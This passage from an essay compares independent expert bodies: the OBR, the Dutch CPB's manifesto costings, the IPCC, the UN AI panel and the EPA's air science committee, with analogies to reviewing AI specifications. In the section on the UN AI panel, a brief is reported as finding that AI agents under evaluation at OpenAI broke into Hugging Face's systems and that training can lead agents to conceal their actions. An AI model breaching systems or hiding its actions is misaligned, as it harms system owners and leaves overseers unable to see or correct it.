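The first Budget after his confirmation came on 28 October, from a new Chancellor, John Healey. The OBR forecast slower growth and higher inflation, according to *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (Hall-Strutt, 2026). The OBR judged that Healey would meet his main fiscal target, but by a reduced margin that was small compared with the risks. Haskel spoke publicly about the forecast that day, according to *Healey faces ‘£11bn hole’ as growth slashed and inflation to rise* (Alencar, 2026).

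The commentator Sam Freedman wrote the next morning that the forecast was by far the most interesting thing about a modern budget, because governments cannot control or leak it (Freedman 2026, *The icebergs ahead*). He is only one observer, but he still treated the OBR's forecast as the independent part of the Budget less than a year after the OBR's own leak.

### Dutch manifestos before the vote

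The OBR may examine only the plans of the government in office. In the Netherlands, the Centraal Planbureau (CPB), a state agency that is formally part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs, has offered since 1986 to cost the plans of competing parties. Participation is voluntary, and CPB has invited only parties that already hold seats in the lower house because its capacity is limited.

CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023) gives the timetable for the election of 22 November 2023. The parties submitted their measures on 21 August. CPB questioned them until the measures were concrete enough to cost, and on 26 September it sent each party the budgetary effects. The parties could then change their plans. On 23 October they received the full economic results and could make further, small changes. They checked a draft for factual errors in early November, and CPB presented all the results on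 8 November.

The published figures cover the measures that a party gave CPB, which may differ from those in its manifesto. CPB compares them with a baseline of unchanged policy. For the election of 29 October 2025, CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025) left out most measures worth less than €200 million and all those that need a decision at European level. To let voters compare what the parties intended, it also assumed that every measure could take effect within the next four-year term. It calls this assumption unrealistic, so its results are not forecasts.

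Ten of the 27 parties on the ballot, by Lezerij's count, took part in 2025: GroenLinks-PvdA, VVD, NSC, D66, BBB, CDA, SGP, ChristenUnie, Volt and JA21. NSC and BBB took part for the first time. The far-right PVV, which had won the 2023 election, did not take part. The ten parties then won 106 of the 150 seats. The table shows how CPB compared four of them.

| Change in annual public spending, 2027–2030 (€ billion) | Total | Health | Education | Defence |
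| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline (unchanged policy) | +30.4 | +16.1 | +1.1 | +3.1 |
| GroenLinks-PvdA (left) | +45.3 | +17.9 | +4.1 | +9.4 |
| D66 (liberal centre) | +49.4 | +8.7 | +6.2 | +9.4 |
| VVD (centre-right) | +20.6 | +6.4 | −0.4 | +9.4 |
| JA21 (right) | +24.3 | +6.7 | +3.0 | +7.1 |

A voter can see at once that these parties nearly agree on defence and differ widely on health. How large the difference looks depends on the baseline. The VVD raises health spending by €6.4 billion, but that is €9.7 billion less than under unchanged policy, so its supporters can accurately call the plan an increase and its opponents a cut.

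The health baseline grows quickly partly because Dutch law entitles patients to care in line with current science, so many new treatments enter the public insurance package without a political decision. If a party proposes to freeze the package, CPB counts this as a saving, although nobody loses a treatment they have now. CPB publishes the figures with and without the baseline, so readers can see where the difference comes from.

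### Writing policy to suit the model

The Dutch economist Arjen Siegmann thinks the exercise is valuable for democracy because it narrows the gap between what politicians and voters know. But in *Doorrekening verkiezingsprogramma’s moet worden herzien* (2024), he also argues that parties have learned to exploit it. Their costing teams look for what he calls "gratis bier" (free beer), measures that do well in the model because it leaves out their drawbacks. For a higher tax on foreign companies, for example, the model counts the revenue but not the harm to the country's competitive position, which CPB cannot quantify.

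The opposite problem affects policies whose benefits the model leaves out. In Siegmann's example, a party that spent more on research and development saw the cost in its results but no gain in growth, although such spending can raise productivity. He argues that this influences which plans parties submit. The choice of indicator can have a similar effect. If CPB reports how many people are below the poverty line, a party can improve its results by moving people just above the line, but not by helping people who remain far below it.

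These figures also reach voters without CPB's caveats. *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau* (Jaspers, 2025), a hostile opinion piece, describes the left's leader, Frans Timmermans, attacking the VVD on television because its plans would put more than 150,000 people into poverty, while his own would lift 170,000 out of it. CPB had advised readers to look at the direction and relative size of the differences between parties, not at exact outcomes.

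DutchNews.nl's *CPB analyses eight election manifestos, public finances stable* (2023) reports that a growing number of parties refused to submit plans to the CPB because they considered its models "neo liberal" and too concerned with money. Only eight parties took part that year. Siegmann writes that after the 2023 election, parties without a costed programme held a majority in the lower house for the first time, and that only one of the four parties in the coalition talks had submitted its plans.

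CPB replied in 2023 that not everything can be calculated. The effects of research spending, for example, are often indirect and slow, so CPB left them out of its figures and said so. Its experts adjust the results where a model fits a measure badly. CPB keeps its exchanges with political parties confidential to give politicians room to try out ideas, which it believes leads to better-founded policies.

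The first part of this reply is honest, but the incentive remains because a benefit that CPB mentions only in the text doesn't improve a party's figures. The argument for confidentiality is weaker. Private revision may well lead to better policies, but it also lets a party adjust its measures to the model, and voters never see what it dropped or why.

CPB does block some tricks. For example, it caps the savings a party may claim from unspecified civil service cuts, because the consequences of such cuts would not be visible.

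The 2025 edition addressed some of the criticism. CPB gave more space to long-term effects and described in words what each party's plans would do for research. With the Dutch environmental assessment agency, it also rated the parties' efforts on climate and nitrogen pollution. It gave parties more help turning their plans into measures, which reduced their workload. CPB kept participation voluntary, although Siegmann had proposed costing the published manifestos without the parties' involvement, as the former CPB economist Wim Suyker did on his own in 2023 for parties that had refused to take part. Siegmann's proposal would end the private tuning of plans and make refusal pointless, but CPB would have to guess what vague promises meant.

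A public reviewer of AI specifications would face the same problem if developers could submit a draft, see the result and try again. Developers would learn which harms the reviewer's world model leaves out, and could write specifications that allow those harms.

### What the cross-country studies found

Economists have also compared many countries to see whether such offices, which they call fiscal councils, improve budgets. One common test is forecast bias, the average gap between a government's forecasts and the actual results. A forecaster who is two points too high one year and two points too low the next is inaccurate but has no bias.

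Most of this work needs a measure of independence that fits dozens of countries. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) keeps a dataset of councils in its member states that records whether each has legally guaranteed independence, a protected budget and access to government information. Debrun and Kinda (2014), in *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility*, used it to study advanced and emerging economies. They found that stronger budgets and better forecasts were linked more to well-designed councils than to councils in general. The features that mattered included independence from politics, a role in forecasting and a strong presence in public debate.

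Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, used a later version of the dataset to study budget forecasts by European Union governments. Governments with a council made more accurate and less optimistic forecasts. The researchers call this evidence tentative, partly because many of the councils were new.

Formal measures of independence also miss much. When the Chancellor bypassed the OBR for the mini-budget, its legal protections did not change, so a dataset built from statutes would not show that he had done so.

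Selection is a harder problem, because governments do not set up councils at random. Suppose two countries each overestimate their growth by 1 percentage point a year before going through the same debt crisis. One then sets up a council, and its overestimate falls to 0.4 points. The other has no council, and its overestimate falls to 0.5 points. Most of the first country's improvement probably came from the crisis, leaving only 0.1 points that the council might have caused. Even that difference may reflect a government that had already decided to be more careful and created the council for that reason.

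European law partly solves this problem. Since 2013 euro-area governments have had to base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed, so some countries acquired a forecasting watchdog they might not have chosen. But in the same years the EU tightened its budget rules and the euro area was recovering from a debt crisis, and either of these could also have made forecasts more cautious.

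## Scientific assessment panels on climate and on AI

A scientific assessment panel reviews a whole field of research, whereas a budget office estimates the effects of one plan. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and in 2025 the United Nations set up a similar panel for AI. Governments must approve every sentence of the IPCC's summaries, but they don't approve what the AI panel writes.

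### How the climate panel writes a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and it has 195 member governments. Its three working groups assess the published literature on the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. The IPCC does no research of its own. A full cycle of reports takes six or seven years.

Governments and observer organisations nominate the IPCC's authors. A bureau of scientists elected by the governments then chooses among the nominees, aiming for a balance of expertise, region and gender. In 2025 it chose 664 experts from 111 countries for the current cycle. The IPCC does not pay them.

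IPCC authors write a first draft, which outside experts review. Experts and governments then review a second draft and a first version of the summary for policymakers. The authors must answer every comment, and review editors check that they do. The 2021 report on physical science drew more than 78,000 comments, which the IPCC published with the answers.

In the last stage, government delegates meet for several days and go through the summary line by line. Each sentence appears on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the chair moves on only when nobody objects. The authors can refuse any wording that contradicts the chapters behind the summary. Governments accept those chapters as a whole without editing them, so they can leave a finding out of the summary or soften it, but they can't easily insert a false one. In return, a government that has approved a sentence will find it hard to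 dispute later.

The IPCC describes its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive, and its principles require reports to be "neutral with respect to policy". This requirement resembles the Congressional Budget Office's rule against recommendations and has the same weakness, because value choices can still enter through how a report groups countries or through the assumptions of the models it relies on.

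### The figures that governments removed in 2014

In April 2014 delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary from the working group on limiting climate change. The authors had prepared figures that showed emissions by the World Bank's country income groups. The figures showed that most of the recent growth in emissions came from upper-middle-income countries, including China.

Several developing countries objected to the figures. The 1992 climate convention instead divides countries into a fixed list of industrialised states with heavier duties and everyone else. Governments were preparing to negotiate the Paris Agreement the following year, and a figure that singled out upper-middle-income countries could have helped those who wanted to replace the old division. The delegates could not agree, so the figures were cut from the summary but stayed in the longer technical summary and the underlying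 chapters.

Some of the report's authors saw this roughly as politicians suppressing science. Three others, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, pointed out in *Science* that summer that no grouping of countries is neutral, and argued that the choice of how to present data has political implications. Suppose rich countries have emitted 700 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over their history and emit 15 billion a year now, while middle-income countries have emitted 300 billion and now emit 20 billion a year. A chart of annual emissions makes the middle-income countries look most responsible, while an equally accurate chart of historical emissions makes the rich ones look most responsible.

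The delegates had a fair objection to using a single grouping, but deleting the figures was a poor remedy. It left readers of the summary with less information about who emits what and no sign of the disagreement. The delegates could have printed several groupings side by side instead.

Delegates at the same meeting cut the text on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, an American economist who had helped write it, complained afterwards that they had removed almost three-quarters of it, because any passage that made one government uncomfortable had to go. A consensus rule gives each government a veto, including governments whose conduct the text describes.

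### Carbon removal in the scenarios

A larger value choice was built into the computer models, so nobody at the Berlin meeting had to argue over it. Research teams use these models to work out how the world could meet a temperature limit at the lowest cost, and the IPCC collects and compares the resulting scenarios. Of 116 scenarios in the 2014 report that were likely to keep warming below 2°C, 101 relied on removing carbon dioxide from the air. In most of them, this meant growing crops, burning them for energy and storing the carbon underground, which nobody had done at anything near the required scale. In the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C, every pathway with little or no overshoot of that limit relied on removing between 100 and 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century. The upper figure equals about 25 years of current emissions.

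One reason is the discount rate, the percentage by which a model reduces the weight of a cost for each year that passes before someone pays it. Imagine that cutting a tonne of emissions today costs $50, and that removing a tonne in 75 years' time will cost $300. If the model only limits total emissions by the end of the century, the two are interchangeable. With a discount rate r, the later cost counts as

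300 / (1 + r)^75

At 5 per cent a year, a common rate in these models, this comes to about $8, so the model's plan is to remove the carbon later. At 2 per cent it comes to about $68, and the plan is to cut emissions now. Using a full model in 2019, Johannes Emmerling and colleagues found that lowering the rate from 5 to 2 per cent more than doubled today's carbon price and reduced later removal by roughly 300 billion tonnes.

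Economists can observe the interest rates that people accept when they save and borrow, but whether those rates should determine what this generation leaves to people born in 2080 is an ethical question. Few of the ministers who read in the summary that 2°C was achievable would have known that this conclusion depended partly on how that question was answered.

In its defence, the IPCC does not run the models or recommend any scenario, and its 2014 summary described large-scale carbon removal as uncertain. It also reported that when modellers ruled out carbon capture and storage, the typical cost of meeting the strictest target rose by 138 per cent, and many models found no solution at all. A careful reader could learn from this how much the target depended on the technology. But a warning in the text has less effect than a hundred scenarios that assume the opposite. Similarly, research spending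 does nothing for a party's figures even when the Dutch planning bureau praises it in words. The climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters wrote in 2016 that relying on removal was an "unjust and high-stakes gamble", since people in poorer countries would suffer most if it failed.

### Mapping the alternatives

In *Cartography of Pathways* (2015), Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who co-chaired the working group in Berlin, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch propose a different role for such panels. They reject the idea that experts can find the best policy, because any ranking of policies involves values. They also reject the idea that politicians should choose the goals and experts should then find the means.

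They object to that arrangement because people often can't judge a goal until they know what reaching it would involve. A voter may favour a limit of 2°C, then learn that the cheapest route needs a vast area of cropland and could raise food prices. She might now prefer another route or a less strict limit. Findings from a search guided by her values would then have given her a reason to reconsider those values.

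Edenhofer and Kowarsch want experts to map possible policy pathways. The experts first ask governments and the public which goals and worries matter to them. They then work out several pathways, each reflecting a different set of values, and describe the costs, risks and side effects of each. The public debates the map and politicians choose a pathway. Experts later check what the chosen policy did and revise the map. They handle value judgements throughout, but state them openly and show what follows from the alternatives.

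Experts could draw up a similar map for a formal specification. For a chemical plant's AI, they would compare limits on large accidents with a slope of 1 and a slope of 2, rather than give one proof that the AI meets a single limit. The comparison would show what each limit permits, what the stricter one costs, and who bears the remaining risk, so a member of parliament could discuss the choice without reading a formula.

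Somebody still has to decide which pathways to include. The 2014 report compared about 1,200 scenarios, but a fairly small number of modelling teams had produced them with similar tools, and nearly all assumed that the world economy would keep growing. A reader who thought that rich countries should consume less would have found hardly any pathway that reflected this view. A large set of similar pathways may even do harm, because it looks complete. Governments may also refuse to publish a set of pathways if one of them is embarrassing, as became clear in Berlin. Edenhofer and Kowarsch's proposal is still the best answer to the problem of hidden value choices, but it works only if people outside the modelling teams can ask for a pathway to be added.

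### The glacier error and the conflict rules

The IPCC's best-known mistake was about a fact rather than a value choice. Its 2007 report on impacts said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Glaciers of that size cannot melt so fast. The date came from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors kept it and the review editors did not insist on a change. Governments did not check the claim line by line because it was in a chapter rather than the summary.

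In late 2009 the Indian government published a paper that disputed such rapid melting, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The IPCC expressed regret for the error in January 2010. In March the UN Secretary-General and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked.

In its report that August, the council judged the assessment process a success overall but found that authors had sometimes expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence. It asked for firmer rules on sources outside scientific journals, more authority for review editors and a permanent executive committee. It also noted that the IPCC had no policy on conflicts of interest. Pachauri had advised banks and energy companies while chairing the panel, and critics accused him of profiting from his position. An accountants'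 review found that the fees had gone to his research institute, not to him, but until then the IPCC had no procedure of its own for answering the charge.

Governments adopted a conflict-of-interest policy for the IPCC in May 2011. Authors and officials must declare their financial and professional interests and keep the declarations up to date. The policy distinguishes interests from opinions, so someone who holds a strong view but stands to gain nothing from it has no conflict. The IPCC is supposed to deal with strong views by putting people with differing views on the same team.

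The following month, a dispute arose over an IPCC report on renewable energy. The IPCC had announced the report in May by saying that renewables could supply close to 80 per cent of the world's energy by mid-century. That figure came from the most optimistic of the main scenarios, and one of the scenario's creators, a Greenpeace employee, was also a lead author of the chapter that assessed it. The IPCC had openly listed his affiliation, but disclosure alone didn't prevent the damage, which came from his helping to judge his own work and from the choice of scenario for the headline.

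### The climate panel in 2026

The United States, historically the IPCC's largest supporter, has now left. It sent no delegation to the panel's meeting in China in February 2025, and NASA ended its contract for the staff who supported the working group on limiting climate change. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the climate convention.

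American scientists can still take part. American universities formed an alliance in 2025 to nominate authors without the government, and some of those nominees are working on the current reports. But without a delegation, the United States gives up its say over the summaries, and its government has not endorsed their conclusions. A future president could bring the country back without a new treaty, since any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may join.

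Even the governments that remain failed throughout 2024 and 2025 to agree on a timetable for the current reports. Small island states and European governments wanted the reports ready for a review of climate action in 2028, while India, Saudi Arabia and others objected that this would rush the work. Oweke observes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Government approval gave the IPCC's findings much of their authority, but it also lets governments delay the panel's work.

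### The UN's panel on AI

The diplomats who designed the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had this record to draw on. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and nominating its experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed that the panel needed protection from large technology companies.

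The UN General Assembly's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), creates a panel of 40 people who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel's task is to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter briefs when members see fit. Military uses are outside the panel's scope. The resolution sets no rules for reaching agreement, reviewing drafts or handling dissent, because governments could not agree on detailed principles, so the members have had to write their own.

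More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, the Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United States objected. Its representative said the country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies open to authoritarian influence, and complained that the selection was not transparent, the Inquirer reported. At the first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected as co-chairs the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

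Four months later the panel published a preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its main warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", meaning that by the time governments have good evidence about a risk, it may be too late to act on it. According to the report, researchers do not yet know whether AI's effects on individual tasks will raise the productivity of whole economies, and evidence that existing rules for AI work in practice "remains thin".

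Because the panel worked quickly, its report does not show who disagreed about what. It presents a "broad consensus" and says that no member need endorse every point. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University (2026) point out that the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as agreement. They also ask why catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems get more attention than the everyday harms of existing ones. The panel may have good reasons for this priority, but it has not published them, so readers cannot tell whether it reflects considered judgement or the interests of the panel's best-known members.

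Even the report's definition of AI, as systems that perceive, learn and act, has drawn this kind of criticism. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that this apparently neutral wording leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and so makes it harder to hold them responsible. The report weakens this criticism by saying elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, but lawmakers tend to copy definitions without the text that qualifies them.

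Tucker and colleagues considered it unclear whether governments could filter the findings of the UN's AI panel, as they do in the IPCC's summaries. The panel states that it had full discretion over its report's content and that its findings need no UN review or approval. Governments can still influence the panel in other ways. They appoint its members, and three governments (Germany, Japan and Spain) help to pay for its work. The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms of reference at a review in 2027.

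### Ties to the funders of AI companies

On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first brief, about AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Four days later the British news site Byline Times challenged the panel's independence. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

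UN documents neither confirm nor refute the particular ties. The resolution requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and to keep doing so once appointed. It does not require anyone to publish the disclosures or specify when a member must step aside. An acknowledgement that members have declared conflicts would therefore not by itself show that anyone had broken the rules. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, writes that the UN assessed the declarations before nominating members and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal. Outsiders cannot check how well this worked because they cannot see the declarations or the safeguards.

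The panel's public donor list includes the three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body built on technology wealth, but no AI company. It does not give amounts or conditions. Oweke counts four panel members whose main job is at a large American technology firm, and such employment is a more direct interest than a shared donor.

Some ties to funders are also on the record. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, started with money from several donors, including Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Both have funded much research on the dangers of AI. If their money had any influence, it might just as well lead a panel to dwell on catastrophic risk as to go easy on the companies. The September brief criticized OpenAI, finding that basic security practices had been overlooked and that current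 training methods can lead agents to conceal their actions. None of this is evidence of capture, and Tucker and colleagues say the same of the gaps they found. But the panel is asking for trust, which it could earn by publishing the declarations.

The climate panel has a standing committee that reviews declarations, but it isn't a perfect model here because the declarations are confidential too. Tucker and colleagues prefer the European Medicines Agency, which puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database. They want the AI panel to add a conflicts committee and rules on recusal, and to replace national donations with a common fund.

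All this is harder in a small field. Bengio is a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the plan for formal specifications and proofs described at the start, and has advised ARIA's programme. He also sits on the advisory board of a British research fund, the Alignment Project, which awarded LawZero a grant of up to £697,756. Kahl finds no wrongdoing and reports the government's answer that the board plays no part in choosing grants. But he is concerned that each institution checks its own decision and nobody checks how the roles fit together. If a panel ever assessed whether formal specifications are a sound basis for regulating AI, several of the people best qualified to judge would have helped invent the method. The Greenpeace episode suggests it would work to let them give evidence but have others write the assessment.

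### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chaired the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that people often confuse with the UN panel's work. Britain commissioned it after hosting an AI safety summit in November 2023, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Governments have very different roles in this report, the UN panel's work and the climate assessments.

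| | Climate panel | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the experts | An elected bureau, from nominations by governments and observers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The chair, whom Britain appointed |
| Who settles the text | Authors write the chapters; governments approve the summary line by line | The members, by broad consensus | The chair and writers, with advice from a panel that governments nominate |
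| Pace | Six to seven years for a full cycle | A report every year, plus briefs | About a year between full reports |

The first full report drew on 96 experts, with advisers from 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. Roel Dobbe, who studies software safety at Delft University of Technology, responded within a week. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that the report treats safety mainly as a property of AI models that engineers can improve with technical fixes. His discipline, system safety, treats it as a property of the whole arrangement of software, operators, managers and rules. A reliable model can be part of an unsafe system, for instance if operators have learned to ignore the model's warnings. Dobbe also asks how the writers chose the risks they covered, and who took part in that choice.

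Dobbe acknowledges that the report recommends a system safety approach, but he objects that this advice appears at the start of one section and not in the executive summary, where policymakers would see it. He doesn't seem to have received a direct reply. The report's second edition gave more space to how companies manage risk and how societies can withstand harm, which partly addresses his criticism, though technical safeguards remain a large part of the report.

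His argument applies even more strongly to formal specifications, because a proof covers only what the world model contains. If the model of the chemical plant includes valves and pressures but not the night shift, the proof doesn't cover what happens when a tired worker overrides the AI. Deciding how much of the organisation to model is partly a technical matter and partly a judgement about whose mistakes the developer should have to plan for.

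### General evidence or a particular specification

Neither AI body could currently examine the plant's specification. The UN panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, and according to its FAQ, it will not set rules or enforce standards. The International AI Safety Report is also a review of published evidence. Neither body can require a developer to hand over a world model, and neither has a standard for accepting or rejecting one. Such an examination needs access to the company's systems, which some independent evaluators have.

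The September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), comes closest to an exception because it deals with one named incident at one named company. The panel can evidently examine a particular case when it thinks the matter is urgent. But the brief uses wider research to analyze something that had already gone wrong, whereas a specification has to be examined before the system runs, and often only the developer has a full copy. The brief also appeared as an advance unedited version, and Oweke notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. That level of scrutiny may be acceptable for an early warning, but it would be a weak basis for approving a chemical plant.

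A panel could supply the general findings that a reviewer of particular specifications would need, such as how often operators override automated controls and which kinds of world model have failed in practice. The next report in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's annual *Preliminary Report* series is due for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027.

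## The US science committee on air quality standards

The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee advises the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on how much of a common pollutant outdoor air may contain. Its task is narrower than that of the climate and AI panels because its advice helps set a single number. The head of EPA must explain any important departure from that advice in writing, but also appoints the committee's members and can dismiss them. Since 2017 the Trump and Biden administrations have each removed the other's advisers, and each claimed this made the advice more trustworthy.

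### A margin that evidence cannot set

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit six common pollutants, including fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and can travel deep into the lungs. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to these limits, set out the legal test in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The head of EPA, the Administrator, must choose the level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety".

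Part of this test is factual. Epidemiologists can estimate how many more people die in places with dirtier air than in places with cleaner air. Whether a margin of safety is adequate is a value choice. It depends on how much risk people should have to live with, how seriously to take an effect that researchers suspect but have not established, and whom the limit is for. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe the limits as meant to protect the most sensitive groups.

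Researchers have found no concentration below which fine particles are harmless, which makes it harder to choose a standard. Suppose a city has 10,000 deaths a year, and each extra microgram of fine particles per cubic metre of air (µg/m³) raises that number by 0.6 per cent. Cutting the concentration from 12 to 9 µg/m³ would prevent about 180 deaths a year, and cutting it from 9 to 6 would prevent about 180 more, so these figures alone don't justify stopping at 9.

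The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the Act forbids EPA to consider costs when it sets a limit, though states can consider them when they decide how to meet it. The Administrator therefore has to choose a limit without weighing what each further cut would cost, which is how most people would decide. One way to avoid this difficulty is to present the choice as a scientific finding. The political scientist R. Shep Melnick accused EPA of doing this by insisting, against the evidence, that safe thresholds existed. Jasanoff (1992) recounts in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* that, in Melnick's view, this freed the agency's political heads from responsibility for the economic and social consequences.

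### Ranges and reasons

In 1977, Congress required EPA to set up the committee. The law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §7409*, calls for seven members, including a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and a state air pollution official. At least every five years, they must review the science and the air quality standards and recommend any changes.

The committee usually recommends a range of levels that its members think the evidence can support, and the Administrator picks one. This does not completely separate facts from values, because scientists who differ in caution will set the ends of the range in different places.

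An EPA Administrator who sets a limit outside the committee's recommended range must publish the reasons. In 2006 the committee recommended an annual limit for fine particles of 13 to 14 µg/m³, but EPA kept the existing limit of 15. The D.C. Circuit sent the decision back in 2009 because EPA had not adequately explained why 15 would protect health, and in 2012 EPA lowered the limit to 12. The duty to explain therefore had an effect, but only after a lawsuit and six years. An AI developer with a similar duty could reject a reviewer's range for the acceptable frequency of large accidents only by giving reasons that a court could review.

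### How advisers and officials draw the line

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied expert committees at the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration. *The Fifth Branch* (Jasanoff 1994) treats such advisers as policymakers in their own right. One of its main ideas, Jasanoff writes in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, is that advisers and officials create the boundary between science and policy as they work together.

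Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, describes a dispute over EPA's limit for ozone. In the late 1970s, EPA's official advisers criticised the data and arguments behind a proposed limit. EPA then consulted a second, more sympathetic group led by Carl Shy, a scientist known to favour stricter controls. EPA argued that the meaning of "adverse health effect" was a policy matter, which its official advisers had no right to review. The episode led to a lawsuit and damaged EPA's reputation for impartial science.

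The meaning of that phrase is partly a scientific question and partly a value judgment. If ozone reduces a healthy jogger's lung capacity by 5 per cent for an afternoon, a doctor can measure the drop, but whether it counts as harm depends partly on what people should have to put up with.

At the next ozone review, EPA consulted the new committee at least twice, first on the agency's summary of the science and then on its staff's reasons for the proposed limit. It also let the members discuss what counted as an adverse effect and how to estimate risk. The committee eventually supported a risk assessment method that had troubled the earlier advisers. Jasanoff acknowledges that EPA had improved the method in the meantime, so the more cooperative procedure does not fully explain the committee's support.

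This account undermines the claim that advisers are independent because they deal only in facts, but it supports a different kind of independence. Jasanoff argues that scientists should discuss the mixed questions with officials but keep a separate institutional role, since outside approval is worth little if the outsiders appear to belong to the agency. She also warns that because the agency chooses its advisers, the committee's balance depends on the experience and integrity of agency staff.

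Negotiation between advisers and officials cannot protect the public if officials can replace any adviser who disagrees with them. There was already reason to worry about this in 1983. Jasanoff reports that a congressional investigation that year disclosed a "hit list" of scientists whom EPA staff had allegedly considered too pro-environment for the agency's Science Advisory Board.

### Scientists with EPA grants

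In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, President Trump's first EPA Administrator, barred people who held EPA grants from the agency's advisory committees. He said that members of three committees had received $77 million in grants over three years, and that advisers should not depend financially on the agency they advise. The concern is reasonable, because a researcher who hopes to renew a grant has a motive not to annoy EPA and may also have to judge the importance of her own findings.

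Opponents replied that EPA awards its grants competitively, after outside scientists review the proposals, and that the money does not depend on the results. They also pointed out that many leading researchers on air pollution hold such grants. The climate panel handles conflicts of interest through declarations and mixed teams of authors, but Pruitt excluded a whole class of experts.

The rule was also lopsided. It exempted employees of state, tribal and local governments that received EPA grants. If an EPA grant could bias an adviser, so could industry money, but the rule did not apply to scientists paid by the industries that EPA regulates. Tony Cox, the consultant Pruitt chose to chair the air committee, had done research funded by the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group.

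The courts rejected the rule without deciding whether grants create a conflict of interest. In February 2020, a federal judge in New York ruled that EPA had not given a reasoned explanation for it. In April, the D.C. Circuit also found the rule arbitrary, because EPA had not justified abandoning its earlier policy of letting grant-holders serve. By then the committee had already delivered its advice on fine particles without the excluded scientists.

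### The panel that met without EPA

The committee's seven members cannot cover every field relevant to air pollution, so EPA had long appointed a larger panel of specialists to help with each review. In October 2018 Andrew Wheeler, then acting Administrator, disbanded the panel on particles, which had about 20 members. EPA wanted to finish the review by the end of 2020 and said that the law assigned the work to the committee. Both points had some merit, since EPA had often missed its five-year deadline and the law does not mention specialist panels. But in April 2019 the committee told Wheeler that it lacked some of the expertise it needed and asked him to bring back the panel or appoint a similar one. He instead gave it a group of consultants who answered written questions.

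Twenty former panel members carried on unofficially. They met in public in October 2019, a year after their dismissal. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, hosted the meeting, and Christopher Frey, an environmental engineer who had once chaired the official committee, led it. The group recommended an annual limit of 8 to 10 µg/m³, sent its advice to EPA and later published its case in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

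The official committee was reviewing the same EPA documents that autumn and could not agree on whether to change the limit of 12. This comparison is the best evidence that the choice of members affected the advice, because both groups had the same studies. The reason they differed is less clear. The unofficial group may have been less willing to accept risk, or it may have understood the epidemiology better, since the official committee had acknowledged gaps in its own expertise.

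Publishing the advice gave everyone outside EPA something to compare with the official version, much as the Congressional Budget Office's second score did in 2025. But the group's report was legally an ordinary public comment, so Wheeler did not have to answer it as he would have had to answer the committee.

### Two committees and two limits

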